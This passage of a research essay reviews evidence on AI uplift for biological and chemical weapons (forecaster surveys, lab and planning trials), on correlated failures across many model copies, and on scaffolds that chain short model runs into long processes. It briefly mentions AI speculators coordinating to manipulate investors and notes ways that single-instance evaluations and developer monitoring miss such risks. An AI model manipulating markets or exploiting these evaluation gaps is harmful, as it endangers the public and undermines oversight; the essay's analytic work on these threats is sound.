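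The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to quantify that judgement. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) describes a survey of 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median respondent gave a 0.3% chance that in 2028 humans would cause, by accident or on purpose, an outbreak that killed at least 100,000 people or did a trillion dollars of damage. When the researchers asked respondents to imagine a laboratory trial in which AI raised novices' success rate from 5% to 25%, the median forecast rose to 0.7%.

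So a fivefold increase in laboratory success only about doubled the forecast risk, presumably because the forecasters think an attacker faces many other obstacles. But if each such outbreak killed 100,000 people, the extra 0.4 percentage points would mean 400 more expected deaths a year. The forecasters also disagreed by a 200-fold range in the first survey, where the middle half of their estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%.

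### Tests of expert knowledge

The closest evidence on the one-response case comes from tests that ask a model a question and grade its answer. The best-known test in this area, the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), appeared in 2025 and covers practical laboratory problems, such as working out why an experiment failed. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a version with 279 questions, 172 of which need images. The test excludes explicitly hazardous material.

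Each question offers a set of statements, and a correct answer has to include every true one and no false ones. With only four statements, a guesser would be right about one time in 16. Expert virologists averaged 22%, with 15 to 30 minutes per question and permission to consult anything except AI and their colleagues. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). Anthropic says its model Claude Mythos 5 was scoring 56% by June 2026.

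These scores are good evidence that the model has the missing expertise and that one question can bring it out. They are much weaker evidence that an attacker would get it, because experts wrote the questions. Someone who knows which details of a failed experiment matter has already done part of the diagnosis. A beginner may leave out the crucial detail, and may not notice if the answer is wrong.

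### Trials in which people use the AI

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested whether beginners can get at this knowledge. Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments a range of difficult problems to solve on a computer, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to AI models raised accuracy from about 5% to 17%, roughly 3.4 times as high. The researchers report it as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds. On the VCT, beginners with AI scored 28%, better than the experts, compared with 5% for beginners with only the internet. Nearly 90% of the people with AI showed no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards.

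AI made no clear difference on one of the eight sets of tasks, a long virology problem on which people scored 53% with AI and 58% without it. The researchers had given everyone the published paper that explained the central method, and they suspect that this removed most of the benefit of using AI. We would expect this result if uplift depends on what other help people have. But the result is somewhat uncertain, because the instructions to participants accidentally left out a required section and some models refused to answer.

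In AI companies' trials, people usually write a plan and experts grade it. Amazon's trial was one of the largest, with usable plans from 527 people who had at most some basic training in the relevant science. One group used the internet to plan an attack, another used an unreleased model from the start, and a third planned without the model and then used it to revise the plan. The graders did not know which plans had involved AI. Gupta and colleagues counted an improvement as material only if it was statistically significant, was at least a tenth of the grading scale, and appeared both in plans written from scratch and in revised ones. Only the improvement in radiological plans met that standard.

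The graders also judged that the model had given expert-level instruction in 19% to 69% of the plans written with its help, depending on the field. So in three of the four fields, the model often gave expert-level instruction without improving the plans enough to count as material uplift. An evaluator who read only the model's answers would have been far more worried than one who compared the plans. Amazon added safeguards against the radiological risk before release, and in a repeat test the model no longer crossed the threshold. The goal in the scenarios was 100 or more casualties, well short of a catastrophe, and nobody carried them out.

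Anthropic ran a smaller trial with more qualified people for its April 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos Preview. Biologists with doctorates had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA, and graders checked 18 points at which a mistake would guarantee failure. The 12 people using Mythos Preview made 4.3 of these fatal mistakes on average, while the 10 using an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, made 6.6. Six people with only the internet wrote significantly worse protocols than the Mythos Preview group. The best protocol had two fatal mistakes. Anthropic adds that a large gap would remain between writing even a perfect protocol and carrying it out.

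The results for Claude Mythos 5 two months later were mixed. In a defensive exercise, pairs made up of a biologist and someone skilled at using AI designed a way to protect rice from a hypothetical engineered fungus. Two of the three pairs with a general microbiologist beat all three pairs with a specialist in plant disease. The pairs took 16 hours to do work that the graders thought would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. In a separate exercise, five teams of three planned a biological catastrophe, and the reviewers found critical gaps in every plan.

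Anthropic takes the risk seriously despite those gaps. In a 2026 post on its biology safeguards, it wrote that Claude Fable 5 could provide "significant uplift" to a malicious actor. A September 2026 review by MCNAIR notes that Anthropic already treats several of its models as able to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known chemical or biological weapons.

### Active Site's laboratory trial

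Most of this evidence concerns what people can write down, but Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, tested what they could do in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 153 people who had almost no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without instruction in a fully equipped laboratory on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a harmless virus. The researchers gave 77 of them the internet and the leading AI models with the safety filters off, and gave the other 76 only the internet.

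Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The point estimate of the uplift was therefore −1.4 percentage points. This surprised most of the forecasters Parry and colleagues surveyed, whose median predictions had been 27% with AI and 12% without.

The trial had only nine successes in total, though, so it can't rule out a sizeable effect in either direction. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, and the researchers calculated that they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Other results tended to favour the AI group. In that group, 69% succeeded at growing human cells, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. When the researchers pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that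 AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

Participants with AI sent an average of 23 prompts a day, or around 850 each over the study. If 850 answers made no clear difference to whether a beginner finished, one answer would be unlikely to. The trial therefore counts against the simplest scenario, in which a complete novice asks a chatbot a question and can then make a weapon.

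It counts for less now than it did in 2025. For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations. They looked at one of the core tasks, which began with choosing components, a step people could do entirely on a computer. Of the 77 people with AI, 60 requested materials. The original analysis had counted 56 of those requests as correct, but many people had asked for extra components and then used the wrong ones. In their final attempts, 33 used the right components, 29 of those also used the right method, and 12 succeeded.

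On the original count, 12 of 56 people (21%) got through the hands-on stage, compared with 12 of 29 (41%) on the new count. The 29 may have been more able, so the others might have done worse than 41% even with the right components. Clumsiness and bad advice from the models both held people back. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes, and they expect that a new trial could show more uplift.

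### Is one response really enough?

Suppose an attack needs several steps, all of which have to work, and each step succeeds independently with its own probability. The chance of overall success is those probabilities multiplied together. If one answer raises the chance of completing a single step from *s* to *s′*, then

$$u = (s' - s) \times (\text{the product of the chances for all the other steps})$$

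In another invented example, an expert attempting a ten-step project has a 95% chance of completing each of nine steps but only a 5% chance of completing the tenth. The project has about a 3% chance of success. An answer that raises the chance of completing the tenth step to 90% raises the project's chance of success to about 57%. For a beginner with a 20% chance at each of the other nine steps, the same answer raises the chance of success by less than one in two million.

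One response is therefore most dangerous when it goes to someone who could almost cause a catastrophe without it, and we have learned least about those people from trials. Active Site's trial covers only novices. In the essay for METR, a co-author of that trial warns that trials with teams of experts will be much harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit and success at new research is harder to define. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than novices, since they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Anthropic's chemistry testers also found that Mythos 5 was more useful to people who knew more.

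A reasonable objection is that this calculation overstates the AI's effect. Someone who needs only one more piece can often get it from a paper, a colleague or another month of trial and error, so their chance at the last step can rise above 5% without the AI. The AI then saves them time but adds less to their chance of eventual success. The experts who tested Mythos Preview described it roughly this way, as a tool that could compress weeks of reading into one session. Saving time still matters if the attacker would otherwise have given up or been caught.

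The evidence on whether longer help is more dangerous is mixed. Anthropic says it mainly studies long, multi-step assistance rather than single questions and answers, because the processes that could cause a catastrophe have many points of failure. But in the trial by Zhang and colleagues, models answering alone often beat beginners who had hours to work with them. On one molecular biology test, a model alone scored 49%, while people with AI scored 25%. People often made the models' answers worse. Still, the scores of people with AI rose over time on most of the tests, and on a broad set of very hard questions they scored 28%, compared with 21% for the best model.

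AI agents can also do more of the work themselves. On *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of practical molecular biology tasks done on a computer, agents with suitable tools matched or exceeded human experts. When Anthropic had Mythos Preview write the virus protocol as an agent, its five attempts averaged 4.0 fatal mistakes, about the same as the people it had assisted. An agent like that gives an attacker a draft of the entire procedure, which helps a person with many gaps in their knowledge far more than an answer to one question does. None of these trials compared people given a single answer with people given a long conversation about the same problem, so the size of the difference is unknown.

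### What an answer leaves undone

*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) describes an older case, involving a model that Collaborations Pharmaceuticals had built to help find medicines. For a conference on the misuse of science, the company changed the model to look for toxic compounds. According to Tech Brew (2022), it took under six hours to propose 40,000 molecules that met the researchers' threshold, including the nerve agent VX and some new molecules with a higher predicted toxicity. The model had no goals in any ordinary sense and no concept of a weapon. Its output was a set of designs, and a design can be far from a weapon.

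The toxicity figures were predictions, though, and the difficulty of designing new poisons may not be what stops attackers. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) called the prospect of AI-invented chemical weapons an "unreasonable spectre" and wrote that the world already has enough chemical agents. If an attacker could use a known agent, a list of 40,000 alternatives adds little to their chance of success.

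Making anything from a design takes tacit skill, practical know-how that is hard to put into words, but some of these skills are much easier to learn than others. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (2026), Jia, Chandler Bostock and colleagues estimate that a person can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without, and can learn to follow a whole procedure in weeks to months, while diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years of experience. They argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills. Active Site's results fit this fairly well for growing cells, which more than half of the beginners managed even without AI, but rather poorly for the full set of core tasks, which hardly anyone finished.

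Automation could eventually reduce the skill users need. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn written requests into experiments on DNA. But people built the laboratory, prepared its chemicals, restocked it and fixed some breakdowns.

Text is less useful for obtaining materials and scaling up production. Active Site gave its participants a stocked laboratory, so its trial did not test whether they could have acquired one. The teams that planned a catastrophe with Mythos 5 found it least helpful for acquisition and production. Anthropic's chemical weapons testers produced plans that looked plausible but ran into physics and scale-up problems that the model could not solve.

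These obstacles make catastrophe from one response less likely, but they are little evidence that a dangerous AI needs a long horizon. An AI agent with a ten-year plan and no body would also need equipment, ingredients and someone to do the physical work. It might have more time to hire people or trick them into helping, but a human attacker also has time and can do the physical work without recruiting anyone.

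### The person and the AI as one agent

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that AI becomes an existential danger when a system has advanced capability, makes and carries out plans, and understands what it would gain from power over people. But a human can supply the planning and the understanding of power, so the AI needs only the capability. An intelligence agency might own a system that is extraordinarily good at breaking into computers and manipulating people but has no aims of its own. Officers would choose the targets and decide when to hide and what to do when something went wrong. Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, had no agency, and the people behind it spent years on the planning.

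This is a good argument that the AI itself needn't have long-term goals. It gives less support to the idea that one response is enough, because the officers in the example would instruct the system for months or years.

One can reply here too that the person and the AI form a single system that plans ahead, since together they have all three of Carlsmith's properties. That seems to describe what happened accurately. The attacker who spent two years on a weapon needed that time, in large part because of the obstacles of skill, materials and scale.

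An evaluator measures a model's horizon before knowing who will use it, and the result is the same whether the next user is a terrorist or a vaccine researcher. Adding the user's horizon to the model's would not make the test more useful. Almost every adult can plan years ahead, so almost every product with a human user would count as part of a long-horizon agent, including a spellchecker and a chatbot that knows no biology. They would all get the same high score, even though they differ in how much they would improve an attacker's chances. Uplift trials are meant to measure that difference.

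Dividing the work between a person and an AI changes how other people can prevent the attack. A human planner has to buy things, talk to accomplices and find somewhere to work, all of which the police can notice, and one person can direct only so many AI systems at once. An AI that did its own planning would not have that limit, which is a fair reason to worry about long-horizon systems separately. The chatbot's developer is in a worse position than the police because it sees only a thirty-second exchange about a technical problem, and harmful requests are often hard to tell from beneficial ones, as Anthropic says of its own biology safeguards.

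## Many copies making the same mistake at once

Actions that are harmless one at a time can cause a disaster if thousands of AI systems take them at the same time. Suppose 10,000 copies of one model each manage a large battery on the same power grid. Every few minutes, each copy reads the electricity price, decides whether to charge its battery, and stops running. Each battery draws one megawatt while charging, and the grid operator keeps 500 megawatts in reserve. The reserve can easily cover ten copies charging at the wrong time, but 1,000 would draw twice the reserve and could black out a region.

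Each copy has a short horizon on all four measures, and no single decision is irreversible or even important. The danger comes from the number of copies and from what they have in common.

### How copies act together without communicating

Correlated failures are errors that tend to occur together across instances (running copies of a model) because they share a cause. The copies in the example have several things in common:

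- the same weights, which are the learned numbers that determine how a model responds to an input;
- the same instructions;
- on some days, the same triggering input, such as a price feed in which someone has entered a negative price by mistake;
- the same grid, so that each copy's action changes the conditions the others see.

The first three are enough for a simultaneous error. The faulty price arrives, thousands of identical models process the same numbers, and most of them start charging. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the copies won't all respond identically, but this may help less than one would hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding by Wu and colleagues that changing the settings that control randomness did not restore variety to the code a model wrote.

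The shared grid adds feedback, which can turn a small error into a large one. Suppose the price feed is fine but 100 copies charge by mistake. The price goes up. Other copies have learned that a rising price often comes before a shortage, so they charge now to avoid paying more later, which pushes the price up again. If each mistaken charge prompts *k* more on average, and *k* is below 1, then

$$\text{total mistaken charges} = \frac{\text{initial mistakes}}{1-k}$$

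With *k* at 0.5, the 100 mistakes become 200, and with *k* at 0.9 they become 1,000. If *k* is 1 or more, the charging spreads until the batteries run out or something outside the loop stops it. The copies don't need to exchange messages or memory for this to happen, though doing so would give them more ways to act together.

Simultaneous error and feedback need different remedies. Using several different models might prevent a simultaneous error, but feedback can spread between different systems if they all react to the same price. A pause can interrupt feedback, but it is too late to stop a simultaneous error if every copy has already acted.

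### How correlation changes the number of failures

Suppose each of *N* instances fails with probability *p*. If we count a failure as 1 and a success as 0, each instance has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). The pairwise correlation *ρ* measures how strongly the failures go together, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if the instances always fail together. Each pair of instances adds 2*ρp*(1 − *p*) to the variance of the total, and there are *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs, so

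$$\text{variance of the number of failures} = Np(1-p)\,[1+(N-1)\rho]$$

With *N* = 10,000 and *p* = 0.001, the average number of failures is 10 whatever the value of *ρ*. If *ρ* is 0, the variance is 9.99 and the standard deviation, its square root, is about 3. If *ρ* is 0.1, the term in square brackets is about 1,001 and the standard deviation is about 100. Even a *ρ* of 0.001 raises the standard deviation from about 3 to about 10.5, because 10,000 instances form nearly 50 million pairs.

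The number of failures can't fall below zero, so a standard deviation of 100 around an average of 10 has to come from a few terrible days. These three invented patterns all average 10 failures a day:

| Pattern | Failures on a usual day | Failures on a bad day | Frequency of bad days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | About 10 | No distinct bad days | – |
| Partial shared failure | 0 | About 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
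| Total shared failure | About 9 | 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

If errors are independent, more than 500 failures on one day is practically impossible, so the grid is safe. With partial shared failure, the operator runs out of reserve three or four times a year. The last two patterns both have a *ρ* of about 0.1, so even an exact value of *ρ* is not enough to work out how bad the worst day could be.

An average error rate doesn't distinguish between these patterns. Someone who tested one copy on 10,000 decisions from different days would expect about ten errors under every pattern. To tell the patterns apart, they would have to give many copies the same input and check whether the copies fail together, and the input that causes the failure might be rare. A year of daily trials would have less than a 4% chance of including the day of total failure.

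Horizon measurements miss it for the same reason. METR tests a model on one task at a time, so the result is the same whether one copy is in use or ten million. METR's raw data do contain some evidence of the problem, because GPT-5 always passed some tasks and always failed others of similar length. This pattern implies a correlation of roughly two-thirds between two attempts at the same task, but the 50% horizon averages over tasks and so doesn't show it.

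Planning horizon, goal horizon and run length also describe a single instance. Osogami's proposed limit on consecutive actions likewise applies to each agent separately, so 10,000 agents that each took one action would all comply with a limit of one.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The US "flash crash" is the best-documented case of automated systems amplifying one another's actions. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces an edited summary of the report by the two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC).

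Investors were already nervous about Greek government debt that day. By 2:30 p.m., the standing offers to buy the E-Mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index, had fallen from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion. At 2:32 a mutual fund company started to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, using a program set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume regardless of price. The sale took 20 minutes, whereas the same company had once taken more than five hours to sell that many contracts using manual trading and programs that took account of price and time.

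High-frequency traders, whose programs trade in fractions of a second, probably bought the first contracts. They rarely hold more than three or four thousand at once, so between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000. They traded nearly 140,000 contracts in those minutes, and as volume rose, the fund's program sold faster. The price fell by about 3% in four minutes. Then, in about 15 seconds, the high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, mostly with each other, and the price dropped another 1.7%. Standing offers to buy had fallen to $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level.

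At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. Buyers came back, and the price then rose nearly 4% in three minutes, according to CME Group, which runs the exchange.

Individual shares had a second crisis just as the E-Mini recovered. Many trading firms' systems paused automatically when prices moved too far, and staff then had to decide whether to resume trading. Berman (2010), an SEC official, explained in *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* that many firms pulled back because they did not know whether the prices were real. With so many buyers gone, Procter & Gamble's shares were down 23%, and a minute later 36%. Berman was struck that there was not $25 million in the whole market to buy the shares at a 23% discount. Over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities went through at prices at least 60% away from their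 earlier level, some at a penny or $100,000.

Most prices were back to normal by about 3:00, the exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades, and the main indices closed down about 3%.

This is good evidence that feedback between simple programs can do a lot of damage in minutes. The fund's program used data from the previous minute and did not look ahead. It's weaker evidence about copies of one model, because the firms used different programs and people made many of the decisions to withdraw. The firms shared a rule, roughly "stop trading when prices move too fast", which is prudent for any one firm but harmful if most of them follow it at once.

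The faulty update that the security company CrowdStrike released in July 2024 is closer to the case of identical copies. Microsoft estimated that it crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights. The machines ran the same software, received the same file and failed in the same way, with no need for feedback. The software did not make decisions as an AI model does, but the outage showed that a shared input can disable millions of copies that pose little danger separately.

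### Why users might converge on one model

*Algorithmic monoculture* means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The word "monoculture" comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a crop if every plant is genetically alike. Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) showed that algorithmic monoculture can do harm even without a shock like a crop disease.

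In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can use its own ranking of the candidates or a more accurate ranking from a shared algorithm. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. They proved that, under two conditions, there is always some algorithm that is more accurate than the private rankings but leaves both firms worse off if both use it than if both keep their private rankings. Each firm still gains by adopting that algorithm, whatever the other does.

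A small invented example shows how this can happen. There are three candidates, and only one is any good. A private ranking puts the good candidate first 50% of the time, second 25% and third 25%. The shared algorithm does so 56%, 22% and 22% of the time. Each firm then has these chances of hiring the good candidate:

| | Other firm uses its own ranking | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
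| Firm uses its own ranking | 40.6% | 38.75% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 44.75% | 39% |

The algorithm is better in both columns, so both firms adopt it and end up at 39%, when they could have had 40.6%. If they share a ranking and it is wrong about the top candidate, the second firm takes the runner-up from the same faulty list. An independent ranking would have given it a new assessment of the remaining candidates. Kleinberg and Raghavan's two conditions are that the second firm does better with an independent ranking than with a shared one of equal accuracy, and that a firm does better when its competitor is less accurate.

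The loss in this example is a slightly worse hire, which is far from a catastrophe. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper limit on the loss in a hiring market where firms take advice, and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. The theory matters more for what it implies about incentives. A company that sensibly picks the most accurate model for its batteries has little reason to care how many other companies picked the same one, so we shouldn't expect the variety that would protect the grid to appear by itself.

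### Do different models make different mistakes?

Variety among models helps only if they fail on different occasions. Kim and colleagues compared 71 language models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a larger set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and about 13%. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even if they came from different companies.

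These figures are not values of *ρ*, because they leave out how often two models fail on the same question. Some of the agreement may also come from mistakes in the official answers. If an official answer is wrong, two good models that give the same correct answer will both be marked wrong, which would make accurate models look more alike in their errors.

In a simulated job market, Kim and colleagues had each firm interview the top quarter of applicants. When 20 firms each used a randomly chosen language model, around 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had chosen applicants at random, about 0.3% would have got none. Some of the rejected applicants may have been unsuited to the job, so the difference may not all be error.

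Voting among models has the same weakness. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, but a majority vote does not show which one.

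*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasts. If their errors are equally large, averaging the three models' forecasts reduces the variance of the error by only about 15%, compared with 67% for three independent forecasters. The correlation between people's errors is usually 0.1 to 0.3, though that range comes from earlier research on other questions. An unexpected event also makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction, so part of the 0.77 would remain whichever models were chosen.

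### AI agents in financial markets

Most of what we know about AI agents in markets comes from simulations and official warnings, because trading firms have been slow to hand important decisions to them. Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in *Agents of change* that these firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, although that could change quickly.

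Language models may well trade more steadily than people. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) found that in experimental markets, the models did not produce the large price bubbles that human traders do, and they relied more on what an asset was worth. But their strategies varied less than people's. A market full of them could have fewer crises on average and still be more exposed to a mistake they all make. The experiment doesn't show which effect would be larger.

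Officials have become more worried. In October 2025 Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, told members of parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that point, but he mentioned herding, in which traders all move the same way, as a possible future risk (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By November 2026 he was warning that trading agents could amplify volatility and threaten the supply of buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published that month, found that common technologies and providers were deepening connections across the financial system.

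EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) describes a warning by Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, that agents might move customers' deposits faster than banks can respond. An agent can complete its task in seconds by moving one family's savings to a safer bank, but if a million agents withdraw savings from the same bank on the same afternoon, the withdrawals can make that bank fail.

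These warnings don't include measurements. The Bank of England, Germany's Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements are trying to produce some through BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), which puts language models in charge of portfolios in a simulated market. Breeden said the central banks want to know which features of an agent's design could cause herding. Her speech cites METR's findings on task length as a sign of growing capability, but she worries about herding because agents might respond alike to the same trigger.

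*How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (Knowledge at Wharton, 2026) describes research on a different danger, in which AI speculators that plan ahead could coordinate to manipulate investors who buy because prices are rising. Shortening the speculators' planning horizon might prevent this, but they could all still misread the same headline.

### Pauses, variety and recovery

Circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically when prices move too far, have a good record. In 2010 a five-second pause helped the E-Mini recover. US exchanges halted the whole stock market several times in March 2020. The MWCB Working Group reviewed those halts and concluded that they had worked as intended and appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm.

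However, a pause has to cover everyone. In 2010, individual firms paused separately, which helped cause the shortage of buyers. Berman compared this to a stadium where half the crowd stands up and half stays seated. Pauses may also be less effective in private or fragmented markets, according to a contribution to the European Central Bank's 2026 forum (ECB, 2026). Breeden has raised the possibility of a market-wide kill switch for faulty AI models.

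Using several suppliers also helps, but how much depends on how different their models are. Suppose ten suppliers each provide 1,000 of the 10,000 battery controllers, and copies of the same model have a correlation of 0.1. If different suppliers' models fail independently, the standard deviation falls from 100 to about 32. If they are half as correlated as copies of the same model, it falls only to about 74. In the larger set of models that Kim and colleagues studied, coming from the same company raised agreement on wrong answers by about 7 percentage points, and sharing a basic design raised it by about 8, from a baseline of around 40%. So using different suppliers seems to reduce the overlap but leave most of it.

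Delays work best against bad updates. If an operator sends a new version to 100 copies first and they fail, the other 9,900 are still running the old one. A staged rollout does not help when a new input exposes an old flaw in every copy at once. Making each copy wait a random few minutes before it acts would give the operator time to notice, but it would also slow responses.

The flash crash also largely reversed within the day, which is a fair reason not to treat it as a near miss for civilisation. But it reversed because only prices had changed. Procter & Gamble's factories were in the same condition at 3:00 as at 2:30, so buyers had good reason to return, and the exchanges could cancel the worst trades. The harm from a week without clean water could not be reversed this way.

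### What would make a shared failure catastrophic

A shared failure could kill people on a large scale only if the copies controlled something people need to stay alive, such as electricity, water or medical supplies, and nobody could safely pause it. A stock exchange can close for 15 minutes without killing anyone, but supply and demand on a power grid have to match from moment to moment, and switching the grid off to protect it causes the blackout the operator was trying to prevent.

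Water pumps, hospitals and refrigerated food all depend on electricity, so a blackout that lasted for weeks across a continent might be a catastrophe, though one that lasted an afternoon would not be. How long a blackout lasted would depend on the equipment and trained staff available to run the grid without the model.

A fallback helps much less if it shares the model's weaknesses. Suppose all 10,000 copies fail together on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. If the fallback fails independently one time in 100, both fail together about once in 2,700 years. If the fallback uses the same model, or another one that fails on the same input, both could fail together almost as often as once in 27 years. Breeden has asked whether important financial firms should have completely separate backup systems, and the case for requiring them looks even stronger for a power grid.

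## Short runs linked into a long process

The 10,000 battery controllers could black out a region without passing anything to one another. When instances do pass on their results, they can build on one another's work, so a series of five-minute runs can become a process that lasts for months. The usual way to link runs is a scaffold, which is software that gives a model tools and memory and passes work from one call to the next.

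### One cycle of a scaffold

Suppose a company wants to repair a program with 1,000 known faults, and no instance may run for more than five minutes. A scaffold could go through the following cycle for each fault:

1. Read a stored record of which faults are fixed, which attempts failed and what comes next.
2. Choose the next small job and write a prompt with only the information that job needs.
3. Start a fresh instance, which does the job and stops.
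4. Check the result, by running tests on the program or by comparing the answers of several instances.
5. If the result passes, save the change and add a note to the record. If it fails, discard it and start another instance.
6. Go back to the record and begin again.

The instance that repairs fault 900 has no memory of the first 899 repairs, but it can read about them in the record. If the record also contains a year-long plan, an instance that looks one step ahead can carry out the next line of it. A goal can pass from one instance to the next in the same way.

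Something still has to supply the plan. It could be a person, a more capable model, or many short runs that each add a line. The arrangement therefore still has a long planning horizon, but a test of any single five-minute instance would not detect it.

### The arithmetic of steps and votes

Long chains are fragile because one bad step can spoil everything after it. In Barak and Edelman's example, 1,000 independent steps that are each 99% reliable will all succeed only about 0.004% of the time.

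Checking each step changes the result enormously. Suppose three instances try every step independently, each with probability *p* of getting it right, and the scaffold goes with the majority. The step comes out right if all three are right or if exactly two are, so its new success rate is

$$p_3 = p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

With *p* at 0.99, this is about 0.9997, and 1,000 steps at that rate succeed about 74% of the time. The company has tripled its costs and made success roughly 17,000 times more likely. Five tries per step do better still:

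| Steps in the chain | One try per step | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 97% | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 74% | 99% |
| 10,000 | Practically 0 | 5% | 91% |
| 1,000,000 | Practically 0 | Practically 0 | 0.005% |

The table's figures hold only if the tries are independent, but copies of one model often fail on the same steps. Suppose that every copy fails on one step in 1,000, on average, and that each copy errs independently 0.9% of the time on the remaining steps. A single try still succeeds about 99% of the time, so an ordinary accuracy test would show no difference from the independent case. But a majority vote of three completes 1,000 steps only 29% of the time, and adding more votes cannot raise that above 37%.

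Voting also needs steps that the scaffold can separate and compare. Two instances that add up the same column of figures should get the same total, but two good opening paragraphs will almost never match. Some mistakes also go unnoticed until much later. If the team repairing the program chooses a bad design at step 10, each of the next 500 repairs might pass its own check before anyone discovers the design can't work.

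### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) is the most striking demonstration so far. It uses the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575. In earlier tests, leading models working alone were reliable only up to five or six disks, or at most 63 moves, and their success rate collapsed beyond that.

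Meyerson and colleagues had the model make one move per call. Each prompt contained the overall strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model replied with the next move and the resulting position, and the scaffold carried only these over to the next call.

For each move, the scaffold collected answers until one was three votes ahead of every other. It threw out any answer that was too long or in the wrong format, because early trials suggested that a model that rambled or broke the format had probably become confused. If the right answer has probability *p* and all the wrong answers agree with one another, which is the worst case, a lead of *k* votes gives

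$$P(\text{all } s \text{ steps right}) = \left[1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{k}\right]^{-s}$$

The model used, GPT-4.1 mini, made a mistake roughly once in 1,000 moves. At exactly that rate, a single try per move would almost certainly fail to finish the puzzle, while requiring a lead of three votes would finish it about 99.9% of the time. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer chains need slightly more votes per step.

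The system made all 1,048,575 moves without an error. It used more than three million calls to a small and fairly cheap model, and no call required planning beyond one move.

Even here the errors were not fully independent. A few moves were much harder for the model than the rest for no apparent reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. If every move had been equally hard, the researchers would have expected the first two votes to both be wrong on at most one or two moves. They saw considerably more such moves when they accepted long answers and repaired badly formatted ones, and fewer when they discarded both kinds. A single move on which the model gave a wrong answer more often than the right one would have been enough to ruin the solution.

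The puzzle is very different from most work, though. The researchers supplied the strategy, there was exactly one right move at every point, and a short prompt could hold everything relevant about the position. They call this a test of execution, as opposed to insight, and leave open whether there are important problems that nobody can break down in this way. In a preliminary experiment, they also had models break down a problem themselves and vote on how to divide it. The results were promising, but the task was multiplying large numbers, which also has one right answer.

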